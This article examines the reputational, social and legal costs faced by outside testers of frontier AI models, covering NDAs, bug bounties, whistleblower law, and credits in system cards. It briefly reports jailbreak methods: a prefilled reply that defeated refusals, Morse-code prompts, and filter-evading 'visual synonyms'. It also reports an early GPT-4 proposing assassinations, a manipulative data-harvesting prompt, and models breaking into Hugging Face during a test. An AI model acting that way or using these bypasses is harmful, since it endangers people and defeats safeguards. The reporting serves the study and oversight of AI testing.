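# Reputational and social costs borne by external testers of frontier AI systems

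## Who tests AI models from outside, and on what terms

In external testing of frontier AI, people who do not work for an AI company examine its most capable models, by arrangement with the company and usually before public release. They look for dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards and ordinary defects. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has brought in outsiders for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August 2022 it began recruiting 41 researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* lists their fields, which ranged from nuclear risk to education.

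Companies want external testers for knowledge their own staff may lack and for the credibility of an outside judgement. Testers want early access and some say in how the company handles the model. But their contracts limit what they may say, critics associate them with the company, and the work can be distressing.

### Kinds of tester

Contracted evaluators are organisations that test models under an agreement with the developer. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its developers' intentions), and Irregular tests how well models can hack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers, says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

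Government institutes run similar tests. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Individual red-teamers try to make a model misbehave to expose its flaws, and companies recruit them for what they know or where they come from. To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. A person who signs up alone usually has no lawyer or press officer. Bounty hunters respond to a company's open offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw.

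Early-access creatives are artists and film-makers who receive an unreleased tool to try out and often to show in public. Developers get early models so that they can build products in time for the launch, and reviewers get them so that they can publish reviews on launch day. All three groups report faults, but their work also publicizes the models to their own audiences.

Independent researchers test models after release, without an agreement with the developer, and have no duty to keep their findings confidential. But they get only the ordinary product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of testing this way: safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, usage limits may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result, and the public already has access to any dangerous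 capability the researchers find. Independent researchers also lack permission to attack the model, so some ask for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith.

### Forms of assessment and pay

The fullest statement of one company's terms is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes three forms of third-party assessment.

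In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about one of a model's abilities. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered abilities including scheming, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. Some teams received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

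In a methodology review, outside reviewers examine a company's tests without repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst a malicious user could do. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to their advice and published its reasons when it rejected a recommendation.

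In subject-matter expert probing, specialists test the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel to try biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. The panel scored how much the answers would help an expert and how much they would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which tries to break particular safeguards.

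A tester's exposure depends a good deal on which of these jobs they do. An independent evaluator signs a conclusion and has to defend it. A methodology reviewer endorses or criticises someone else's experiment. An expert who fills in a survey supplies material for a conclusion that the company writes. The Frontier Model Forum also counts as assessment some work that is closer still to hired labour, in which outsiders simply add expertise or staff to the developer's own team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, puts a recent Goodfire project in that class. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will place researchers inside OpenAI, and the main readers of their findings will be OpenAI's own staff.

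OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, as direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. No payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline compensation on principle. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, currently declines it. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, neither the lab nor its staff take a fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

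The rule on results removes the most blatant conflict of interest, a fee for a favourable verdict, but testers still need developers to invite them back. (Bug bounties, by contrast, pay only when testers find a flaw.) Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, said that because companies open their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Even an evaluator who takes no money depends on that goodwill. Scarcity gives qualified evaluators little bargaining power, because a developer with no legal obligation to invite anyone can usually do without a particular evaluator.

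Testers get access, influence and credit as well as money. Access is valuable enough to anyone who studies these systems that Ahmad and colleagues list it among the risks of red teaming, because early users may gain an unfair lead in research or business. Testers have influenced at least some systems. Red-teamers found that DALL-E's filters missed "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden image, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before launch. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise credits CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has little reason to publicise advice it ignored. Credit comes through a mention in the company's documents or a report under the evaluator's own name, such as METR's on GPT-5.

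### Four kinds of cost

A reputational cost is a loss in what others think of the tester, as when clients, journalists, officials or strangers come to doubt the tester's honesty, independence or skill. A social cost is damage to the tester's relationships with peers and audience, as when colleagues keep their distance, followers leave, or a secret strains a friendship. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. An evaluator whom politicians accuse of bias may keep every friend in the field. A red-teamer who cannot discuss work with colleagues may feel cut off from them even though nobody thinks less of the red-teamer.

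Legal costs are claims for breach of contract, lawsuits or prosecutions over the testing, fees for legal advice, and the milder sanction of a suspended account. Psychological costs are distress and exhaustion caused by the material, secrecy or other people's hostility. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one cost may do nothing for another. For example, a company's promise to pay a tester's legal bills does not restore the tester's reputation.

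### The course of a release

Before a release, the company recruits testers to suit the open questions about its model and the sort of attacker it fears. OpenAI wanted scientists and security specialists for GPT-4, but gave more weight to experience of misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3. Being selected is itself a reputational risk, because people may think the company chose testers it likes. Sometimes the company also decides which individuals from a testing organisation can take part. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

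Testers then sign an agreement, which normally includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and often gives the company the right to approve what they publish. The agreement limits what testers can say and puts anyone who breaks it at legal risk. The secrecy it requires can also isolate testers.

The tester then receives a checkpoint, one saved version of a model that is still changing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Ahmad and colleagues explain the trade-off between early and late versions. An early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A late version resembles the product but leaves less time to make changes. The difference between versions also puts the tester's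 reputation at risk, because the public uses the released model and may blame the tester for a fault in a version the tester never saw.

During testing, red-teamers write prompts, save the answers, and classify each finding by type and seriousness. They have to think like an attacker and read what an attacker would want to read. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can lower productivity or cause psychological harm, particularly to members of marginalised groups, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Tests can also hurt outsiders, which raises the question of who is to blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

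That July, some testers told Axios that they had far less time to test models before release than they once did, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single, capped connection to the model with other testers and reach the limit before they can finish a large evaluation. Axios did not say how many testers were affected, but companies' release documents also suggest that testing time is short. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had about a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models. The code, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already proven safe or a reasonable search finds no evaluator.

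The testing period for GPT-4o was longer than these figures. OpenAI gave its red-teamers successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. The comparison is loose, however, because that was a four-phase campaign involving many individuals rather than one organisation's evaluation of a nearly finished model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can catch obvious problems in a week with tools they already have. They usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in that time, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Developers have reasons to keep the window short, since a longer one ties up their staff and can delay a launch. Over 20 business days, the model may also change so much that evaluators end up testing a version the company no longer plans to release. But the reputational risk of a hurried test falls partly on the tester, who may have to answer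 publicly for missing problems that could not be found in a week.

A few organisations are now getting more time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will work inside the company. Transluce has six weeks. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These projects examine training and internal use as well as finished models, so they add to pre-launch tests but do not lengthen them.

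When the testing ends, the tester writes a report and the company reviews it. OpenAI says it checks these reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published detailed reports after this review. This is the second point at which staying silent can harm a tester, because the tester now has a finding that could go unreported.

The company then publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's testing and risks and often summarises the external testers' work. A reader who sees a tester's name beside a new model may think the tester endorses it, even though the company wrote the summary and decided to release the model.

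After a launch, artists and reviewers who had early access may face their audience's anger about AI in general, whatever they made or wrote. Evaluators face a different kind of suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. Because this criticism is about who the testers are, better test results would not remove the reputational cost.

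Criticism can also come before any results. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complained that the embedded assessors would have far less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Although the complaint was against the company, it could also hurt the assessors, because readers will discount their findings if they believe the assessors saw too little. Apollo Research secured some protection in advance through an agreement that lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of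 its work.

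## What testers may not say

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Some of these agreements require testers to keep their own findings and the contract itself confidential, along with information about how OpenAI's models work.

OpenAI says it requires NDAs so that it can share non-public information with testers. It calls the NDA excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from at least two templates, since the tester is a "Supplier" in two of the three and a "Researcher" in the third. A tester who signed one version cannot rely on a right that appears only in the other. Other developers may use different wording.

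### OpenAI's clauses

The Supplier confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI's business, products or technology that the tester gains through the work, the terms of the agreement, and whatever the tester produces (the "Supplier Work Product"). The tester must keep all this "in strict confidence" and may use it only to do the job for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that they receive from someone free to share it. The excerpt gives no end date for these obligations.

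A separate Supplier clause on research publications partly relaxes the confidentiality clause. The tester may use the work for research, academic publication, science or education on three conditions: the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before anyone else sees it. The review's stated purposes are confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit refusals to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer.

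The publication clause also makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with any work the tester created by using them. A version or snapshot is non-public if OpenAI has not released that specific version by the date on which the tester proposes to publish. The outputs of a tested checkpoint therefore leave this category on launch day if OpenAI releases that checkpoint, but stay in it indefinitely if OpenAI releases a different version.

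The Researcher clause is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets (roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it), which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A Researcher may publish results from a generally available model in noncommercial research without OpenAI's approval, but needs written approval to publish results from an unreleased version.

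Two years is a long time in a field where OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in under three months. A tester who waits the full two years still has to judge whether a model's behaviour is a trade secret, and could face a legal claim if they judge wrongly.

### A journalist calls in September

Suppose a tester finds in June that a checkpoint will help a fraudster impersonate a bank, and reports the flaw. In August OpenAI releases a different version. In September a journalist finds a similar flaw in the product and asks whether the tester missed it.

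The Supplier confidentiality clause bars the tester from answering "I found it in June and reported it", because the finding is work product. The tester also cannot quote the clause. The tester can repeat whatever OpenAI has already published, such as a summary in the system card, and can point out that OpenAI has publicly said its assessors sign NDAs.

The Supplier publication clause does little to help the tester. The June checkpoint is still a non-public model in September, so the tester needs OpenAI's written permission to describe how the checkpoint behaved. Even if a finding is no longer confidential, a newspaper interview about it may not count as research or education. The tester could look for the flaw again in the August product, but if the new results count as work product, OpenAI has to approve them too.

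A tester with the Researcher clause has a better option. They can reproduce the flaw in the August version, publish a noncommercial paper about it without asking OpenAI, and send the paper to the journalist. The paper would prove that the flaw exists in the product, but not that the tester found it in June, because the June transcripts that show this remain confidential. If OpenAI repaired the flaw before launch, the tester has nothing to reproduce and cannot take credit for the repair.

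In each case the tester may deny the accusation but cannot show the dated report that would disprove it. OpenAI can publish its own account of the testing at any time, and it can approve the tester's account, as it has approved other evaluators' reports. But a company facing criticism over a flaw has little reason to let the tester publish proof that it knew about the flaw two months before launch.

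### Bug bounties with and without NDAs

Bounty hunters accept similar restrictions with no guarantee of being paid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions about biological dangers. Participants had to sign an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must still sign an NDA.

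Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a comparable rule. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) quote the rule as barring disclosure of any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. They point out that a jailbreak often works on more than one company's models, and that neither NDA clearly allows the person who found it to warn the other companies.

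Both companies also decide how serious a submission is, usually by criteria that participants cannot see. A participant who thinks the company has underrated a flaw cannot say so publicly. After OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that people who had signed would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, started in 2026, has much looser terms. The company set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, days after launch, over an alleged jailbreak that unlocked hacking abilities. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it invited security researchers to submit such jailbreaks, without payment, through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an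 NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which badly needed to show the government that it had a credible process. Another possible explanation is that security researchers have published flaws on agreed timetables for decades and would expect to do so here, whereas biologists have no comparable custom for weapons information. Either way, the cyber programme shows that a leading developer can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without requiring the people who send them to stay silent permanently.

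### Researchers outside any programme

A researcher who has joined no programme has not promised to keep quiet, but has few good ways to disclose a finding. Posting a powerful jailbreak online gives it to criminals before the company can block it. Reporting it privately requires a way to reach the company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have.

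Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle these problems, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could flag a bad answer but could not explain the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and the form for legal complaints included a notice that Google might take no action.

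In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the email address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with its models. The message included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

This is one case, told by the person who sent the report, and xAI may have acted on it without replying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence later, but they have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence. Whatever the reason, Barton-Cooper can say publicly that the report went unanswered but cannot safely publish the full evidence of how serious it was, so readers have to take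 its severity on trust.

Personal contacts help somewhat. Gleave knows people at several developers and can get their attention, which most researchers cannot do. In FAR.AI's experience, companies still dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

### Whose interests secrecy serves

Some of this secrecy prevents serious harm. Evaluators working on biological weapons or hacking need test questions and model answers that would be useful to an attacker. A full account of a jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it, so each additional reader adds to the risk until the company blocks the method. On Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest possible score for how easily an attacker could obtain it.

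Evaluators also have reasons for secrecy. If they publish their test questions, later models may train on them and score well without the underlying ability. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published for an international network of government evaluation bodies, recommends withholding a large share of the questions for this reason. It also recommends adjusting the level of detail for each audience. Developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive findings under controls, and the public should get enough to judge the result without learning the attack.

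The commercial argument for confidentiality is that a company will show more to testers who cannot repeat what they see. OpenAI has shown some assessors unrestricted models and chains of thought, which a competitor would value. A tester who refuses all confidentiality does not get that access, and for many evaluators the better evidence is worth signing an NDA.

These arguments do not justify everything in the contracts. ISED defaults to openness and asks evaluators to state which version they tested, under what conditions, and their relationship with the developer. Someone who signed OpenAI's Supplier confidentiality clause may need permission to disclose any of these facts. Keeping the agreement's terms secret does not hinder attackers, and OpenAI has published some of them without evident harm. The secrecy hurts testers, because showing people the contract is the easiest way to answer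 suspicion about their independence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs prevent premature publication, but argue that current ones protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside attack, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. The best evidence for their argument is Anthropic's ban on discussing flaws it has already fixed. A fixed flaw can still be dangerous if the same attack works on a rival's model, yet the NDA may stop the tester from warning that rival.

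The older practice in software security was coordinated disclosure. Researchers kept a flaw from the public for a few months while the company fixed it, but they could tell other affected parties in the meantime, and they published afterward. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". AI companies' NDAs keep embarrassing results hidden and deny testers credit for finding them. This doesn't prove that the companies wrote the NDAs for that purpose, since cautious lawyers also tend to draft broad confidentiality terms.

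### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Contracts are only one reason testers stay silent. In 2022, OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from its GPT-4 red-teaming project for talking to outsiders, and he kept quiet about it for about a year. He told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. (His answer to the title's question is "probably not".) The 80,000 Hours podcast carried a longer version.

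In August 2022 OpenAI gave Labenz's company, Waymark, a customer that makes video advertisements with AI, an early look at the model that became GPT-4. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how powerful the model was, asked to join any safety review it had, and became one of about 30 red-teamers. By Labenz's account, only half of them were actively engaged and OpenAI gave them little guidance. Labenz dropped other work and tested the model unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. Other testers reportedly received $100 an hour, but Labenz never asked about pay and OpenAI did not bring it up.

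The first version would do anything a user requested. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse such requests. This version refused when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible, but it complied once he typed the first few words of a friendly reply for it. OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce the failure, and Labenz offered them screenshots.

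Labenz supported the release of GPT-4 because he thought it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but he worried about its successors. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 and how it planned to control stronger models. OpenAI staff said they had a plan but could not discuss it. Labenz told them that this was "an uncomfortable position" and that someone more senior ought to know, and they did not forbid him from telling someone more senior.

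Labenz then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about it. They suggested going to OpenAI's board. The board member Labenz met had seen a demonstration but had never used the model, and promised to look into it. Soon afterwards, the people running the red team called Labenz to a video meeting, said they had heard that Labenz had talked to outsiders, and ended Labenz's part in the project. Another red-teamer had told them. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race to build more.

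The board member later sent a message saying that, according to the team, Labenz had been "guilty of indiscretions", and that the board would now handle the matter internally. In the written account, Labenz reports that the team had told the board member that Labenz was "not to be trusted". The company had directly damaged Labenz's reputation with its own director after Labenz raised the concern, and the director ended the conversation before Labenz could reply.

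Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided to wait. ChatGPT launched that November, which was reassuring because it used a weaker model and its safeguards worked much better than those Labenz had tested. During 2023 Labenz spoke publicly about testing GPT-4 but did not mention the board member or the removal. Labenz also kept quiet about a prompt that got GPT-4 to trick people into revealing personal information. The prompt kept working through successive updates, although Labenz reported it to OpenAI each time.

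Labenz stayed silent partly to avoid advertising a criminal technique or appearing to attack OpenAI, and partly because Labenz had come to think better of the company's safety work. Labenz also feared damaging the relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. That mattered to Waymark's staff, and after what Labenz called "a little bit of tit for tat" there was little desire for more. A tester whose business depends on the developer has reason to be discreet even without a contract.

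All of this comes from Labenz, including the words attributed to OpenAI. Labenz admits that the memory of the meeting with the board member may have changed with retelling. OpenAI had a real grievance, since Labenz had told outsiders what an unannounced model could do. The clauses OpenAI published in 2025 would forbid that. A conversation with one of the company's own directors is harder to see as a leak. Labenz later warned the red-team organisers that showing people alarming behaviour without telling them anything about the plan would radicalise some of them. By Labenz's account, the organisers replied that they had learned a lot from this first round and would do some things differently.

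### Whistleblower protection for people who are not employees

A tester who believes that a company is hiding a serious danger might look to whistleblower law. OpenAI's Researcher clause permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, such as a response to a subpoena, provided that the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception does not cover voluntary reports to a regulator, and whether the law protects those depends on the tester's status and location.

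California's main AI safety law, SB 53, does not protect external testers. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk to the authorities. It also bars contracts that would prevent such a report, according to the text on FindLaw. The law defines a covered employee as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes external testers because they do much the same work but are not employees.

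LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that contractors fall outside both SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law. Organisations that evaluate models get no protection either, even for helping a government investigation. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few testers fit that description. An earlier version of the bill protected "employees and contractors", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the final version for leaving out consultants and external auditors as well.

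A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and it went to committee. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) were still urging Congress to improve it in August 2026, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The bill covers current and former independent contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about violations of federal law and reports about a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". The second kind matters because many AI risks break no law. An employer could not fire, threaten or blacklist someone for either kind of report, and no contract could waive the protection.

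Unpaid testers would probably get nothing from the bill, because it defines an employer as someone who pays "any compensation" to the individual in exchange for work. Labenz, who took no money, would seem to fall outside it. The case of Transluce's staff is less clear, because they take no fee but OpenAI covers their computing costs. There may also be a gap for researchers at paid evaluation firms. If OpenAI pays the firm and the firm pays the researchers, the firm is plainly their employer, but OpenAI may not be, and OpenAI is the party with a motive to exclude them from future tests.

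The bill also protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the organisation who have the authority to act, so it would not help the tester whom the journalist called in September. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and to forbid employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports.

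European law covers the widest group. Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among the people it protects. The directive itself lists volunteers, so testers do not lose protection simply because they are unpaid. It also protects some public disclosures, for instance when there is an urgent public interest or the person risks retaliation. Since August 2, 2026, it has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Officials began enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People with a professional connection to a developer can report breaches through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

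But a tester still has to connect the complaint to a breach of EU law, and a dangerous flaw does not by itself show that the developer broke any rule. According to guidance from AIWI, protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. A tester in Berlin who signs an agreement under California law may therefore be able to report to Brussels and still have no European protection if the company retaliates.

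## Being named in a model's release

A company may name testers in its launch documents even when they are allowed to say very little about their work. The credit is valuable because a confidential project often leaves nothing else to show a future client, employer or funder. The company also benefits, because a respected name in a system card may lead readers to trust the model more, even if the tester had doubts about releasing it.

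### Credits and disclaimers

In the 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers by name. It added that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. One of the 41 is Nathan Labenz, whom OpenAI had removed from the project the year before. The list omits his removal and how much work each tester did, so everyone on it seems to lend the same support.

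The disclaimer separates testers from OpenAI's plans and policies, but not from the system card itself. Just before the disclaimer, OpenAI says that the testers "informed our risk assessments as well as the System Card output", so a reader could reasonably assume that they agree with what OpenAI wrote about the risks. OpenAI also thanks 14 people for their comments on drafts without adding a disclaimer, although readers are especially likely to assume that someone who read the text in advance approves of it.

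Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it engaged more than 50 experts, but it doesn't explain the difference. Some testers may have asked to stay anonymous, or OpenAI may have counted the people who commented on drafts, since the two lists together contain 54 different names. Anonymous testers avoid association with the launch, but they give up the credit, and outsiders have to take the company's word for their qualifications.

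OpenAI credited one outsider in the same card more precisely. Shane Jones, a software engineer, had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI described the flaw and thanked Jones for reporting it. Few readers would mistake this credit for Jones's approval of GPT-4, because it is for reporting a specific fault.

OpenAI repeated the disclaimer in *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. The credits name 25 testers, three of whom had also tested GPT-4.

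Contracted evaluators may have more say over how a company presents them. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the version in the system card. The 41 GPT-4 testers appear only in a list that OpenAI wrote. But by approving the text, METR also became answerable for all of it, including any changes Anthropic made.

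Seeing METR's name could also lead readers to overestimate how much independent testing took place. METR's assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR added a small number of its own tests during 10 business days of access. It explained this in the summary, but someone who reads only that METR evaluated the model will not know it.

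These examples come from two companies, three years apart, and are too few to show how AI developers' cards usually treat testers.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

People can also contribute to a company's launch without knowing the company is involved. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it and signed NDAs to keep them secret. Most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use the problems, according to a contractor's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

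On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. This was the first public sign that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the sentence did not mention that OpenAI also had access to the problems.

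Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 holdout problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore use FrontierMath to check its progress while building a model. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

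The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025, after the contractor complained online that Epoch had not informed the mathematicians. Six contributors told Carina Hong, a mathematician then at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. The six were a small share of the more than 60 contributors, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but their answers suggest that the missing information mattered to at least some contributors.

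Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised, saying that Epoch "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent" with the mathematicians. He initially said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark. Epoch later said more precisely that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly name it. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract explains only part of Epoch's silence, because it never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch told only some of them.

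Besiroglu also described the holdout set as a safeguard already in place. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch now promises to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish the same information without being asked. This fixes the timing problem with FrontierMath, where OpenAI allowed disclosure only after the mathematicians had finished their work and could no longer decline to do it. Epoch also said it would contact the FrontierMath contributors individually.

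The mathematicians wrote test problems but did not test a model, so nobody could take their participation as a judgement that o3 was safe. The controversy does not seem to have hurt their reputations either. Most of the criticism was about Epoch and OpenAI. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus, for example, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The mathematicians mainly lost the chance to decide whether to help OpenAI.

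External testers who work through an intermediary can lose the chance to make an informed choice about taking part. A researcher at an evaluation firm, or a red-teamer whom a contractor recruits, may never see the agreement with the developer. They depend on the intermediary to tell them who is paying, who owns the results and who else will see them. If the intermediary leaves something out, their names or work may support a launch they would have refused to help.

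### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR had extensive access when it studied how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. It released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

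METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

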